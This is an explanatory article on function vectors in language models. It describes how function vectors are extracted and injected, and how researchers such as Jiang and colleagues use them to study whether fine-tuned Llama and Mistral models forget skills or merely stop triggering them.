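# Function vectors, instruction tuning and catastrophic forgetting in language models

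## What function vectors, instruction tuning and catastrophic forgetting are

A function vector is a list of a few thousand numbers taken from the activity inside a language model. When researchers add it to the model's activity on another prompt, the model performs a particular task. For example, GPT-J, an open model from 2021, continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but continues it with Amsterdam when researchers add the function vector for naming capitals. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They worked out how to extract function vectors and built a set of more than 40 simple tasks to test them on.

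Researchers have since used function vectors to study what further training does to a model. After a language model's first round of training, developers usually tune it to follow instructions before releasing it, and they or their customers may tune it again for narrower jobs. Each round of tuning can make the model worse at things it did well before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Test scores can reveal this loss but not its cause, so researchers look inside the model and compare its function vectors before and after tuning.

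### Heads, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The models discussed here are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token in the prompt has its own vector, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It carries the embedding and the outputs of earlier layers to later layers, but does no processing itself.

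Attention heads are the parts that move information between tokens. Every layer has a number of them working side by side, and each one draws on the residual streams of some earlier tokens, transforms what it finds and adds the result to the stream of the current token. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16 heads, so 448 heads in all. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, has 1,024. Each layer also holds a multilayer perceptron, a block of artificial neurons that works on one token at a time. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

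$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the perceptron and $a_{\ell j}$ the output of head number $j$. Because all of this is addition, a researcher can swap out the contribution of one head, or add a vector of her own, and let the rest of the model run as usual. The experiments on function vectors depend on this.

They also depend on in-context learning, a model's ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). A prompt with a few such examples is called few-shot, and one with none is called zero-shot. Given the few-shot prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a capable model continues with "Yellow". The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer it from the pairs. Researchers found function vectors while looking for where a model represents the task it has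 inferred.

### From a base model to a tuned one

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had post-training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models produce the fact, but they respond to the prompt differently.

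Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), usually comes first. The developer trains the model on pairs of prompts and good responses, still by next-token prediction. Preference tuning then uses pairs of responses, one better than the other, to shift the model towards the better one. In the newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers problems such as mathematics questions. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, a fixed rule checks these answers in place of a learned model of human preferences.

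The stages of training use very different amounts of data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists the amounts for Olmo 3, a family of open models. The base model trained on about 6 trillion tokens in its main training run. The line of models that reason at length before answering then trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Checkpoints exist for each stage, so researchers can look for the stage at which a change appears.

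To say how much a model has changed, they often use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over the possible next tokens,

$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. Its value depends on which model is $p$. If the base model gives two possible answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 with the base model as $p$ and 0.37 with the tuned model as $p$. Some training methods add the KL divergence to the quantity that training minimizes, which keeps the tuned model close to the base model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the divergence from the base model, measured only on the new task, is a good predictor of how much a model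 forgets of its old tasks.

Many of the forgetting experiments train their models with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and trains an addition to it, so that the layer computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

where $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds almost 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8 (the width of $B$ and the height of $A$), the addition holds 65,536. $B$ starts out as all zeros, so that training begins from exactly the original model. The savings cost little in quality: on a set of language-understanding tests, RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters, averaged 89.0 with LoRA and 88.9 with full fine-tuning, although LoRA trained only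 0.8 million parameters.

A model can forget even with all its old weights in place, because it runs on the sum of those weights and the addition $BA$. Subtracting $BA$ restores the old model exactly.

### How to extract a function vector

Todd and colleagues began with a crude version. They gave GPT-J many few-shot prompts for antonyms, averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12, and added this average to prompts that contained one new word and no examples. The model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time, so the average encoded the task to some degree, along with everything else the residual stream carries at that point. The full procedure narrows the search to the attention heads that matter for the task.

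It starts with a set of few-shot prompts for one task, say country to capital: "Italy → Rome, Japan → Tokyo, Peru → Lima, Kenya →". The set includes only prompts on which the model ranks the right answer highest. For each head, the researchers record the output at the last token and average it over the prompts. This average, $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ for task $t$, is the head's typical output while the model is doing the task.

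Next they spoil the prompts by shuffling the answers: "Italy → Lima, Japan → Rome, Peru → Tokyo, Kenya →". The pairs no longer follow any rule, and the probability of "Nairobi" drops. Now they run the model on the spoiled prompt again, but replace the output of one single head with its average from the good prompts. Researchers call this kind of replacement patching. If the probability of the right answer $y$ goes up, that head must have been carrying something about the task. The size of the rise is the causal effect of the head:

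$$CE = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head patched}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

In an example with invented numbers, the model gives "Nairobi" a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.45 once the researchers patch one head in layer 9. That head's causal effect on this prompt is therefore 0.35. Patching another head raises the probability to only 0.11, an effect of 0.01, so the researchers exclude that head.

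The researchers repeat this for every head, average the effects over many prompts and many tasks, and keep the heads at the top of the ranking. Todd and colleagues kept 10 heads for GPT-J and 20 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and scaled the number up for larger models, to 100 for the 70-billion one. The ranking pools all the tasks, so one set of heads serves for antonyms, capitals and translation alike. What changes with the task is the output of those heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs on it:

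$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j)\,\in\,\text{top heads}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

If there were three such heads, and their average outputs had only two numbers each, say (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 3), the function vector would be their sum, (3, 4).

Injection is the test of whether the vector works. The researchers add it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way up the stack (layer 9 in GPT-J), while the model processes a prompt that gives no useful information about the task. Todd and colleagues report these accuracies, averaged over six tasks:

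| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These percentages cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten good examples, so they measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector can bring out. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% with the vectors and no examples, somewhat less than on the main six. The vectors also work in running text unlike the prompts they came from. For example, when GPT-J continues "When I think of x, I usually", where x is a query word, it never gives the antonym without the antonym vector but gives it 61.1% of the time with the vector.

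The vector's effect falls sharply when researchers add it in late layers, which suggests that it triggers computations in subsequent layers and relies on them to carry out the task. It also contains more than a list of likely answers. Converting the vector for capitals directly into token probabilities does produce city names (Moscow, Bangkok, Paris), but when Todd and colleagues built a substitute vector that matched only the top 100 tokens, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 58.1% on capitals and from 48.2% to 4.8% on antonyms.

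Other papers vary this method. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends it from worked examples, which yield a demonstration function vector, to prompts that state the task in words, which yield an instruction function vector. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads without the shuffled prompts, by how far their output on task prompts differs from their average output on general text. This takes only one run of the model per prompt.

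Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently found much the same thing in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. Todd and colleagues (2024) note on their project page that the two preprints went online on the same day. Hendel and colleagues ran a model on some examples followed by a dummy query and took the whole residual stream at the final arrow symbol in one middle layer, without searching for heads. They then used it to overwrite the same layer and position in a run that contained only the real query. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this "task vector" preserved around 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the models without it reached 10 to 20%.

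In their most telling test, Hendel and colleagues gave the model a prompt whose examples turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, but injected a vector from a task that turned them into "-ing" forms. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. They conclude that in-context learning has two separable parts: task inference, in which the model compresses the examples into a vector, and task execution, in which it applies that vector to the query. The dispute over forgetting is largely about which of the two breaks.

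### Comparing two function vectors

To see whether fine-tuning has changed a function vector, researchers extract the vector for the same task before and after and compute the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. If the vector is (3, 4) before fine-tuning, as in the example above, and (4, 3) afterwards, the products add up to 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If it is (4, −3) afterwards, the products cancel and the similarity is 0. Length doesn't affect the result, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, even though the longer one would change the model's activations more when injected. Real function vectors have thousands of entries (4,096 in the smallest Llama 2), and with that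 many, two directions chosen at random nearly always have a similarity close to 0.

### How much these heads matter

We could learn little about forgetting from this if function-vector heads played only a minor role in in-context learning. There was some reason to suspect they did, since many researchers had credited in-context learning to induction heads instead. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "Kenya Nairobi" appeared earlier in the text and "Kenya" comes up again, the head promotes "Nairobi".

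Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for both behaviors and took the top 2% for each. The two sets shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. The scores are still correlated, and a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads in its model.

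They then disabled between 1 and 20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average, and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random heads, but mostly because some heads score high as both kinds. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still cut accuracy severely. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

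Earlier work had reached the opposite conclusion partly because it measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads do matter more than function-vector heads on that measure, except in the smallest models. In the Pythia models, which come with checkpoints from throughout training, induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, but saw none change in the other direction.

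The evidence that few-shot performance depends on function-vector heads is fairly strong, at least for base models, the only ones this comparison covers. Yin and Steinhardt found unusually low function-vector scores in Llama 2, and could only guess that its architecture is the cause. This complicates the research on forgetting, much of which uses that model.

### Forgetting, and two ways it could happen

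Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of measured performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. There are several ways to measure that performance, and the amount of forgetting found can depend on which one is used.

The simplest way to measure forgetting in a model that learns a series of tasks is to test it on each task right after it learns that task, test it on all of them again at the end, and subtract the final average score from the earlier one. If three tasks score 80, 70 and 60 right after training and 70, 65 and 60 at the end, the average falls from 70 to 65 and the forgetting score is 5. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this measure and also track the change in scores on general tests outside the series, such as common-sense questions and counting objects.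 They run the general tests with no examples and with five, since a model may lose its ability to learn from examples while still answering questions well without them.

A change in average accuracy can understate forgetting, because newly correct answers offset lost ones. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore count the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after. If a model goes from 80 to 70 correct answers on a 100-question test, it may have lost 15 and gained 5, in which case forgetting is 15%, not 10%. Some of the lost answers were lucky guesses, so they subtract the number expected from guessing. With four options per question and error rates of 0.20 before training and 0.30 after, that is (0.20/3) × 0.30, or 2 points, which leaves 13%.

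By this measure, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting in widely used post-training pipelines, far less than the literature on training models on one task after another would suggest. The effect is traditionally called "catastrophic" regardless of its size in a given model. They also caution that a tuned model that no longer gives a correct answer may still have the knowledge and just need a different prompt to produce it.

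That caution motivates the experiments on function vectors, which examine whether a tuned model fails at something it used to do because training has damaged the skill or because the prompt no longer activates it. Jiang and colleagues call skills in the first case "overwritten" and those in the second "overshadowed". An overwritten skill is gone or broken, and the model would have to relearn it. An overshadowed skill still works, but the model now responds to the old kind of prompt by doing something else, typically something closer to the task it trained on last.

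Jiang and colleagues write the distinction as a formula. Let $\theta$ stand for the task that the model performs, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the answer. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid \theta, x)\,P(\theta \mid x)\,d\theta$$

Here $P(\theta \mid x)$ is task inference, how strongly the prompt calls up each task, and $P(y \mid \theta, x)$ is task execution, how well the model does once a task is in place. As an invented example, suppose that before fine-tuning a question about Kenya calls up the capital task with probability 0.9, that the model then names the right capital with probability 0.9, and that no other task leads to the right answer. The model succeeds 81% of the time. If fine-tuning cuts either probability to 0.2 and leaves the other alone, the success rate falls to 18%. The test score is therefore the same whether the skill has been overshadowed (the first probability fell)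 or overwritten (the second fell).

Injecting the old function vector for capitals could in principle show whether the skill was overshadowed or overwritten, because it supplies the task directly, whatever task the prompt would have activated. Accuracy should climb back towards 90% if the skill was only overshadowed and stay near 20% if it was overwritten. Jiang and colleagues tried this kind of intervention and concluded that forgetting is mostly overshadowing. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is less direct evidence, since it shows only whether the heads still output the same signal, not whether later layers still act on it as before.

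## Llama 2 fine-tuned on a series of tasks: knowledge stays, instruction following falls

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply function vectors to forgetting, in *Interpretable Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*. The paper appeared in June 2024 and was retitled *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* in November. Its results come only from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. That model is small and old by now, and newer ones may forget differently.

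### Two ways to ask for the same fact

Jiang and colleagues put each test question in two forms to separate what a model knows from whether it does what the prompt asks. In the plain form, the prompt $x$ is "The capital city of Japan is" and the right continuation $y$ is "Tokyo". The probability of that continuation, $P(y \mid x)$, is called the knowledge probability. In the instruction form, the prompt also tells the model to choose from a numbered list of four cities, and the right answer is "4". The probability of "4" is the instruction probability, $P(y^c \mid c, x)$, where $c$ is the instruction and $y^c$ is the answer in the form it requires. A model that has lost the fact should fail in both forms, while one that still produces "Tokyo" but no longer produces "4" has kept the fact and lost the ability to answer as instructed.

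They then used LoRA to fine-tune the model on six tasks, one after another. The tasks come from *TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for forgetting in chat models. In order, the model learned to judge the stance of Chinese social media posts, classify central bank statements as hawkish or dovish, summarize city council meetings, complete Python code, answer school science questions and do arithmetic. Each task had 5,000 training examples. Throughout, Jiang and colleagues also tested the model on four general multiple-choice tests outside the training data, including CommonsenseQA and the social science questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

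By the end of fine-tuning, accuracy on the general tests had fallen by 10.24 points in the instruction form but risen by 1.93 points in the plain form. On these tests, the model seems to have kept its knowledge but become worse at using it to pick an option. The original model did slightly better with worked examples in the prompt than without, but the tuned model scored 14.67 points lower with them.

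The two measures separate knowledge from instruction following less cleanly on some of the other tasks. In one, the correct answer is the last item in a list ("build") in the plain form and its Spanish translation ("construir") in the instruction form. A model that fails only the instruction form may have forgotten some Spanish. The general tests don't have this problem, because their instruction form only adds a choice between options.

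Wang and colleagues had trained five chat models on all eight TRACE tasks and reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that the models gradually lost factual knowledge. When they trained all the weights, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 barely changed on MMLU (46.56 to 46.43), but the 13-billion-parameter version fell from 54.61 to 41.88, and Vicuna 13B fell from 56.16 to 37.93. With LoRA, the smaller Llama 2 also fell, to 42.28. However, their MMLU prompts were multiple-choice questions with five examples, and Jiang and colleagues found the worst damage on that kind of prompt. Testing the larger models without the examples would show how much of the drop is lost knowledge.

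The two papers agree that instruction following declines. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the tuned and original Llama 2 models' answers to everyday requests, and the tuned models did much worse, especially those trained with LoRA. *SEFE*, a 2025 paper on models that take images as well as text, draws a similar distinction between "superficial" forgetting, in which answers drift into the format of later tasks, and "essential" forgetting, in which the knowledge itself is lost.

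### The instruction vector

To find out what had changed inside the model, Jiang and colleagues extracted a function vector for each task, which they call an instruction vector. They used prompts with ten worked examples, each including the instruction, and ten heads in layers 9 to 16, taken from earlier work by Todd and colleagues. Because the prompts contain examples, the vector is closer to a demonstration function vector than to an instruction function vector, despite its name.

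On CommonsenseQA, injecting the vector raised zero-shot accuracy from 24% to 68%. Removing it from a model that was performing well cut accuracy from 52% to 0%. Guessing among the five options would give about 20%, so a score of 0% suggests that the model had stopped giving an option letter at all. The vector therefore probably controls the form of the answer at least as much as its content. Random vectors had a negligible effect. Injection also helped with antonyms and with translating the last item of a list into Spanish, and removal made the model worse at sorting news articles by topic.

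### A stable vector in a model that forgets

The function vector for CommonsenseQA hardly changed direction during fine-tuning, which suggests that training did not damage it. After all six TRACE tasks, the vectors extracted before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the outputs of randomly chosen heads. Yet accuracy with ten examples had fallen to 17.25%. Jiang and colleagues also trained the model on FUNC, a series of six simple tasks that they adapted from Todd and colleagues. After that training, the vector for the Spanish translation task had a similarity of 0.79 to the original, compared with 0.48 for random heads, and accuracy with ten examples had fallen to 26%.

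They also put the original outputs of the ten heads back into the tuned model. This did little to restore accuracy, so they concluded that changes in the vector don't cause forgetting. However, in a 2025 follow-up on four models, Jiang and colleagues found that forgetting correlated with shifts in the vector.

The 0.95 is limited evidence for two reasons. First, the vector is an average over prompts that the model gets right. If Jiang and colleagues used the same filter after training, an accuracy of 17% would leave them with about 35 of their 200 validation prompts, and the signal is most likely to have survived on these. Second, they used the same ten heads throughout, but found that by the end of training other heads had some of the largest causal effects. If the original ten no longer matter much, their stable output is weak evidence. Putting the old outputs back is a better test because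 it measures how changing what the heads contribute affects accuracy.

The similarity between the vector and the residual stream while the model answered a prompt without examples did follow accuracy. For the Spanish translation task, it was 0.249 just after the model had learned the task, when accuracy was 65%. Over the next four tasks, the similarity dropped and accuracy fell to 1%. So the ten heads could still produce much the same vector when the prompt contained examples, but an instruction without examples no longer activated it as strongly.

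The best evidence that the old skill was overshadowed comes from adding the function vector to the tuned model. After the TRACE tasks, the model answered 3% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly without examples and 15% with ten. Adding the vector from the original model raised accuracy to 49%, and adding the one from the tuned model raised it to 47%. The later layers could evidently still carry out the task once they received the vector. Part of the recovery is probably just a return to answering with a letter, since 3% is far below the 20% or so that guessing would give. But the recovered scores are well above 20%, so the model must also have been choosing sensibly among the options.

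It is a little puzzling that adding the vector helped so much when restoring the old outputs of the same heads helped so little. One possible explanation is that injection has a stronger effect. Restoring the outputs changes little because they had hardly changed during fine-tuning, while injection adds the vector on top of them, which may be enough to outweigh what the new tasks taught the model. This would fit the view of Jiang and colleagues that new, specialized patterns suppress the old ones without erasing them, though they report this recovery for only one task.

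### Training with a vector that fades out

If new patterns crowd out the old ones, it might help to keep the old ones active while the model learns. Jiang and colleagues therefore inject the vector during training. When the model trains on task $t$, each of the ten heads outputs

$$a_{\ell j} + s\,\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

where $a_{\ell j}$ is its ordinary output, $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is its average output on good few-shot prompts for that task, and $s$ falls gradually from 1 to 0. At the start the vector is present at full strength, so the model can use the abilities it already has for the task and has less need to build a separate route to the answers. By the end it has to manage without the vector. The injected vector belongs to the new task, so the method needs no data from the tasks it is meant to protect.

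The second part of the method is a penalty on the KL divergence between the model's predictions without the vector and its predictions with the vector at full strength:

$$KL\big(P_M(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\|\,P_{M+v}(\cdot \mid c, x)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model in training and $M+v$ is the same model with the vector added. The penalty, which has a weight of 0.05, pushes the model to behave on a plain instruction as it would with the vector in place. (Jiang and colleagues print a minus sign in front of this term. That must be a slip, because minimizing it would drive the two sets of predictions apart.)

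They added their method to four existing ways of training on a series of tasks. The simplest trains a new LoRA addition for each task and freezes the earlier ones. O-LoRA also keeps each new addition orthogonal to those before it. Elastic weight consolidation (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*) pulls each weight back towards its old value, most strongly for the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Li and Hoiem (2016) designed the fourth method, *Learning without Forgetting*, for image classifiers. It records the old network's outputs on the new task's images before training, then penalizes departures from those outputs during training.

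These are the scores after the six TRACE tasks, with the score after adding the vector method to the right of each arrow:

| Training method | General tests, no examples | General tests, with examples | TRACE tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.76 | 54.31 | 18.68 |
| LoRA, one addition per task | 48.69 → 54.75 | 26.73 → 45.85 | 47.60 → 47.20 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.80 → 54.94 | 43.96 → 54.58 | 47.70 → 46.69 |
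| Learning without Forgetting | 52.71 → 52.93 | 54.44 → 54.49 | 34.68 → 34.65 |
| O-LoRA | 36.68 → 49.08 | 26.48 → 46.35 | 38.22 → 39.78 |

The four methods lowered scores on general tests without examples by an average of 5.03 points before the addition and raised them by 0.16 points after it. The average score with examples rose from 37.90 to 50.05 according to the paper, though the entries in the table average 50.32. Accuracy on the new tasks hardly changed.

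The first of these averages makes general forgetting look more widespread than it was, because O-LoRA lost 16.08 points while two of the other methods lost almost nothing. Without O-LoRA, the average loss is 1.36 points, which the vector method turns into a gain of 1.45. The improvement with examples is more convincing because it is large for three of the four methods. The paper doesn't explain why ordinary LoRA training loses 4.07 points here when instruction accuracy fell by 10.24 points in the first experiment on the same model and tasks.

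### Does the protection depend on function vectors?

Learning without Forgetting doesn't use function vectors, but it preserved almost all of the model's general ability, both with and without examples. Adding the vector method to it made almost no difference. Keeping a model's outputs stable can therefore be enough to prevent this kind of forgetting, so the success of the vector method is only weak evidence that forgetting works through function vectors.

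Learning without Forgetting scored 34.68 on the new TRACE tasks, 12.92 points below ordinary LoRA training. Elastic weight consolidation with the vector method scored 46.69 and kept general ability as well as Learning without Forgetting did. The practical advantage of the vector method is therefore that the model can learn the new tasks and keep its old abilities.

Even this comparison depends on the settings. Li and Hoiem's method, Learning without Forgetting, has a weight that balances performance on old tasks against performance on new ones. Jiang and colleagues took their settings from earlier papers, and a smaller weight might have narrowed the gap. The gap also varies. On a series of 15 mostly simple classification tasks, Learning without Forgetting trailed ordinary LoRA training by 8.72 points, but on FUNC it led by 57.91 to 43.34.

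The table also doesn't show which part of the vector method produces its effect, because Jiang and colleagues report results for the fading injection and the KL penalty only in combination. Like Learning without Forgetting, the penalty constrains the model's outputs, but it compares them with those of the current model plus the vector rather than those of the old model. Results for each part alone would show whether the injection matters.

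Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method usually doesn't protect what the model has just learned, and that it needs to be combined with another method to do so. FUNC was an exception. Adding the vector method to ordinary LoRA training raised the average score on its six tasks at the end of training from 43.34 to 69.48. They suggest that the model could fit these new skills into computations it already had because the tasks have simple, unambiguous instructions. They also warn that summing the outputs of a few heads gives a vector quickly but is sensitive to noise in the prompts, and may not capture everything the model uses to follow an instruction.

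## Does forgetting follow the shift of function vectors?

The 2024 experiments suggested that changes in function vectors have little to do with forgetting, since the vector for CommonsenseQA kept its direction while accuracy collapsed. Jiang and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors*, a larger study presented at ICLR 2025. Scores on old tasks tended to fall when the function vector turned away from its original direction and to rise again when it turned back. They also added and subtracted function vectors in the tuned models to test whether the shift causes the forgetting.

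### Four models and six series of tasks

Jiang and colleagues studied four chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, where the number gives the parameters in billions. They arranged 26 tasks from SuperNI, a collection of language tasks with expert-written instructions, into six series of five. Two series contain classification tasks, two contain generation tasks (the model writes free text instead of choosing a label), and two mix both kinds. The model trains on each task's 1,000 examples ten times. The paper reports 21 runs, covering three series for Llama 2 13B and all six for each of the other models.

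Training used LoRA at rank 8, applied only to the query and value matrices of the attention heads. The query matrix helps determine which earlier tokens a head reads from, and the value matrix determines what it takes from them. In the smaller Llama 2, this trains about 4.2 million parameters per task. The perceptrons keep their original weights, so training can't damage whatever skills those weights hold. This setup may therefore favor overshadowing over overwriting.

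After each task, Jiang and colleagues gave the models four tests from outside the series: HellaSwag (choosing which of four endings best continues a short passage), CommonsenseQA, everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset, and Object Count (counting the items in a list). They ran each test with no examples and with five. The scores measure the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, which for multiple-choice questions is the same as accuracy. Each test has 190 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and differences of two or three points mean little.

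### What the models forgot

This table shows how the average score on the four tests changed between the original model and the end of each series. The number before the slash is for prompts without examples, and the number after it is for prompts with five examples.

| Training series | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification 1 | −4.5 / −19.6 | −5.2 / −8.6 | −0.7 / −5.9 | +2.4 / −4.9 |
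| Classification 2 | +1.7 / −1.0 | −0.1 / −5.5 | +10.3 / −2.6 | |
| Generation 1 | −3.3 / −9.5 | −10.7 / −16.3 | −5.2 / −12.7 | −5.1 / −12.2 |
| Generation 2 | −7.8 / −21.5 | −15.3 / −18.7 | −1.3 / −21.8 | |
| Mixed 1 | −3.4 / −12.9 | −10.2 / −12.8 | −1.2 / −8.3 | +4.7 / −4.7 |
| Mixed 2 | +1.7 / −12.3 | −0.1 / −14.1 | +2.4 / −4.9 | |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that generation tasks cause more forgetting than classification tasks. Llama 3, for example, lost 10.7 points without examples after the first generation series and 5.2 after the first classification series. Average scores over all the runs also fit this conclusion. Without examples, they rose by 0.5 points over the seven classification runs and fell by 7.0 over the seven generation runs. With examples, they fell by 6.9 points after classification and 16.1 after generation.

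One exception is that the first classification series hurt the smaller Llama 2 more than the first generation series did, especially with examples in the prompt (19.6 points compared with 9.5). This matters because most of the later analysis uses that model.

It is also hard to tell which difference between the tasks the contrast reflects. All five tasks in the first classification series are sentiment analysis, mostly of product reviews, and all five in the first generation series are summarization. Summaries are much longer than sentiment labels, and the models learn from every token of the answer, so they learn from many more tokens in 1,000 summaries than in 1,000 labels. The amount of training may explain part of the difference.

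The models also forgot some of the series tasks. Between learning a task and the end of the series, scores fell by at most 2.3 points in the first classification series and by 5.6 to 7.9 points in the first generation series. The difference between the two series is larger in relative terms, because summaries get low scores to begin with. The smaller Llama 2 lost over a fifth of its summarization score, which fell from 25.0 to 19.4, but under 3% of its sentiment score, which fell from 86.1 to 83.8. The largest point drops were in the second mixed series, at 17.4 for the smaller Llama 2 and 22.2 for Llama 3.

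Large changes on individual tasks can cancel out in the averages. Mistral's average score without examples seems to have fallen by just 1.3 points in the second generation series, but its HellaSwag score fell from 73.7 to 33.7 while its Object Count score rose from 5.0 to 52.1. The original Mistral could already count objects fairly well when it saw five examples (37.9), so its score of 5.0 without them probably reflects answers in the wrong form. Training on other tasks seems to have fixed that. These tests therefore measure both ability and answer format, much as in the 2024 experiments.

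The most consistent result concerns learning from examples. In all 21 runs the average score with five examples fell, and it always did worse than the score without examples. After the sentiment series, the smaller Llama 2 fell from 58.95 to 24.21 on HellaSwag with examples, which is no better than guessing among four endings. Without examples it fell from 57.89 to 47.37, a loss of 10.52. (The text of the paper gives this loss as 8.94, which is the figure for the summarization series.)

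Jiang and colleagues attribute the steeper decline to the step in which the model infers the task from the examples. They think the tuned model has learned to respond to nearly any set of examples with something close to the vector of the task it trained on last. The prompt format may be an additional, simpler cause. Every SuperNI training prompt contained an instruction and a single input, so the models spent thousands of training steps without having to use a worked example.

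Scores also sometimes recovered without any training on the old task. During the summarization series, the smaller Llama 2's Object Count score dropped to 67% of its original value after the second task, rose to 122% after the fourth and ended at 146%. Llama 3 ended the same series at 73%. Recovery alone can't explain a score above the original, and format may again play a part. Still, the drop and the return to the original score are hard to explain if training had erased the skill.

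Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report a cleaner example of such a recovery in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They taught a transformer facts about invented people, then trained it only on new people. Its recall of one set of old facts collapsed, partly returned while it was still training on the new facts, and then slowly declined. They trace the collapse to a shift that moved all the old representations in the same direction, which blocked recall without erasing the facts. This recovery happened within a single run on one kind of data, so the rebound on Object Count may have another cause.

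### From a formula to a measurement

The formula that separates task inference, $P(\theta \mid x)$, from task execution, $P(y \mid \theta, x)$, comes from this study. In it, the task $\theta$ is an abstract variable that nobody can observe. Jiang and colleagues make it measurable by identifying it with the function vector. The argument is that adding the vector $v_t$ makes a model perform task $t$, so a model running with $v_t$ in place behaves like one that has settled on that task:

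$$P(y \mid x, \theta = v_t) \rightarrow f_t(y \mid x)$$

where $f_t$ is the model's own way of doing task $t$. If the formula is right, a model can forget because the prompt no longer produces the right vector or because $f_t$ has deteriorated. Many older remedies, such as elastic weight consolidation, protect the weights and so are mainly a defense against the deterioration of $f_t$. Jiang and colleagues argue that forgetting comes primarily from the prompt producing the wrong vector, in other words from overshadowing. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, cite the paper for a more cautious claim, that some declines reflect how models access and apply knowledge they have retained.

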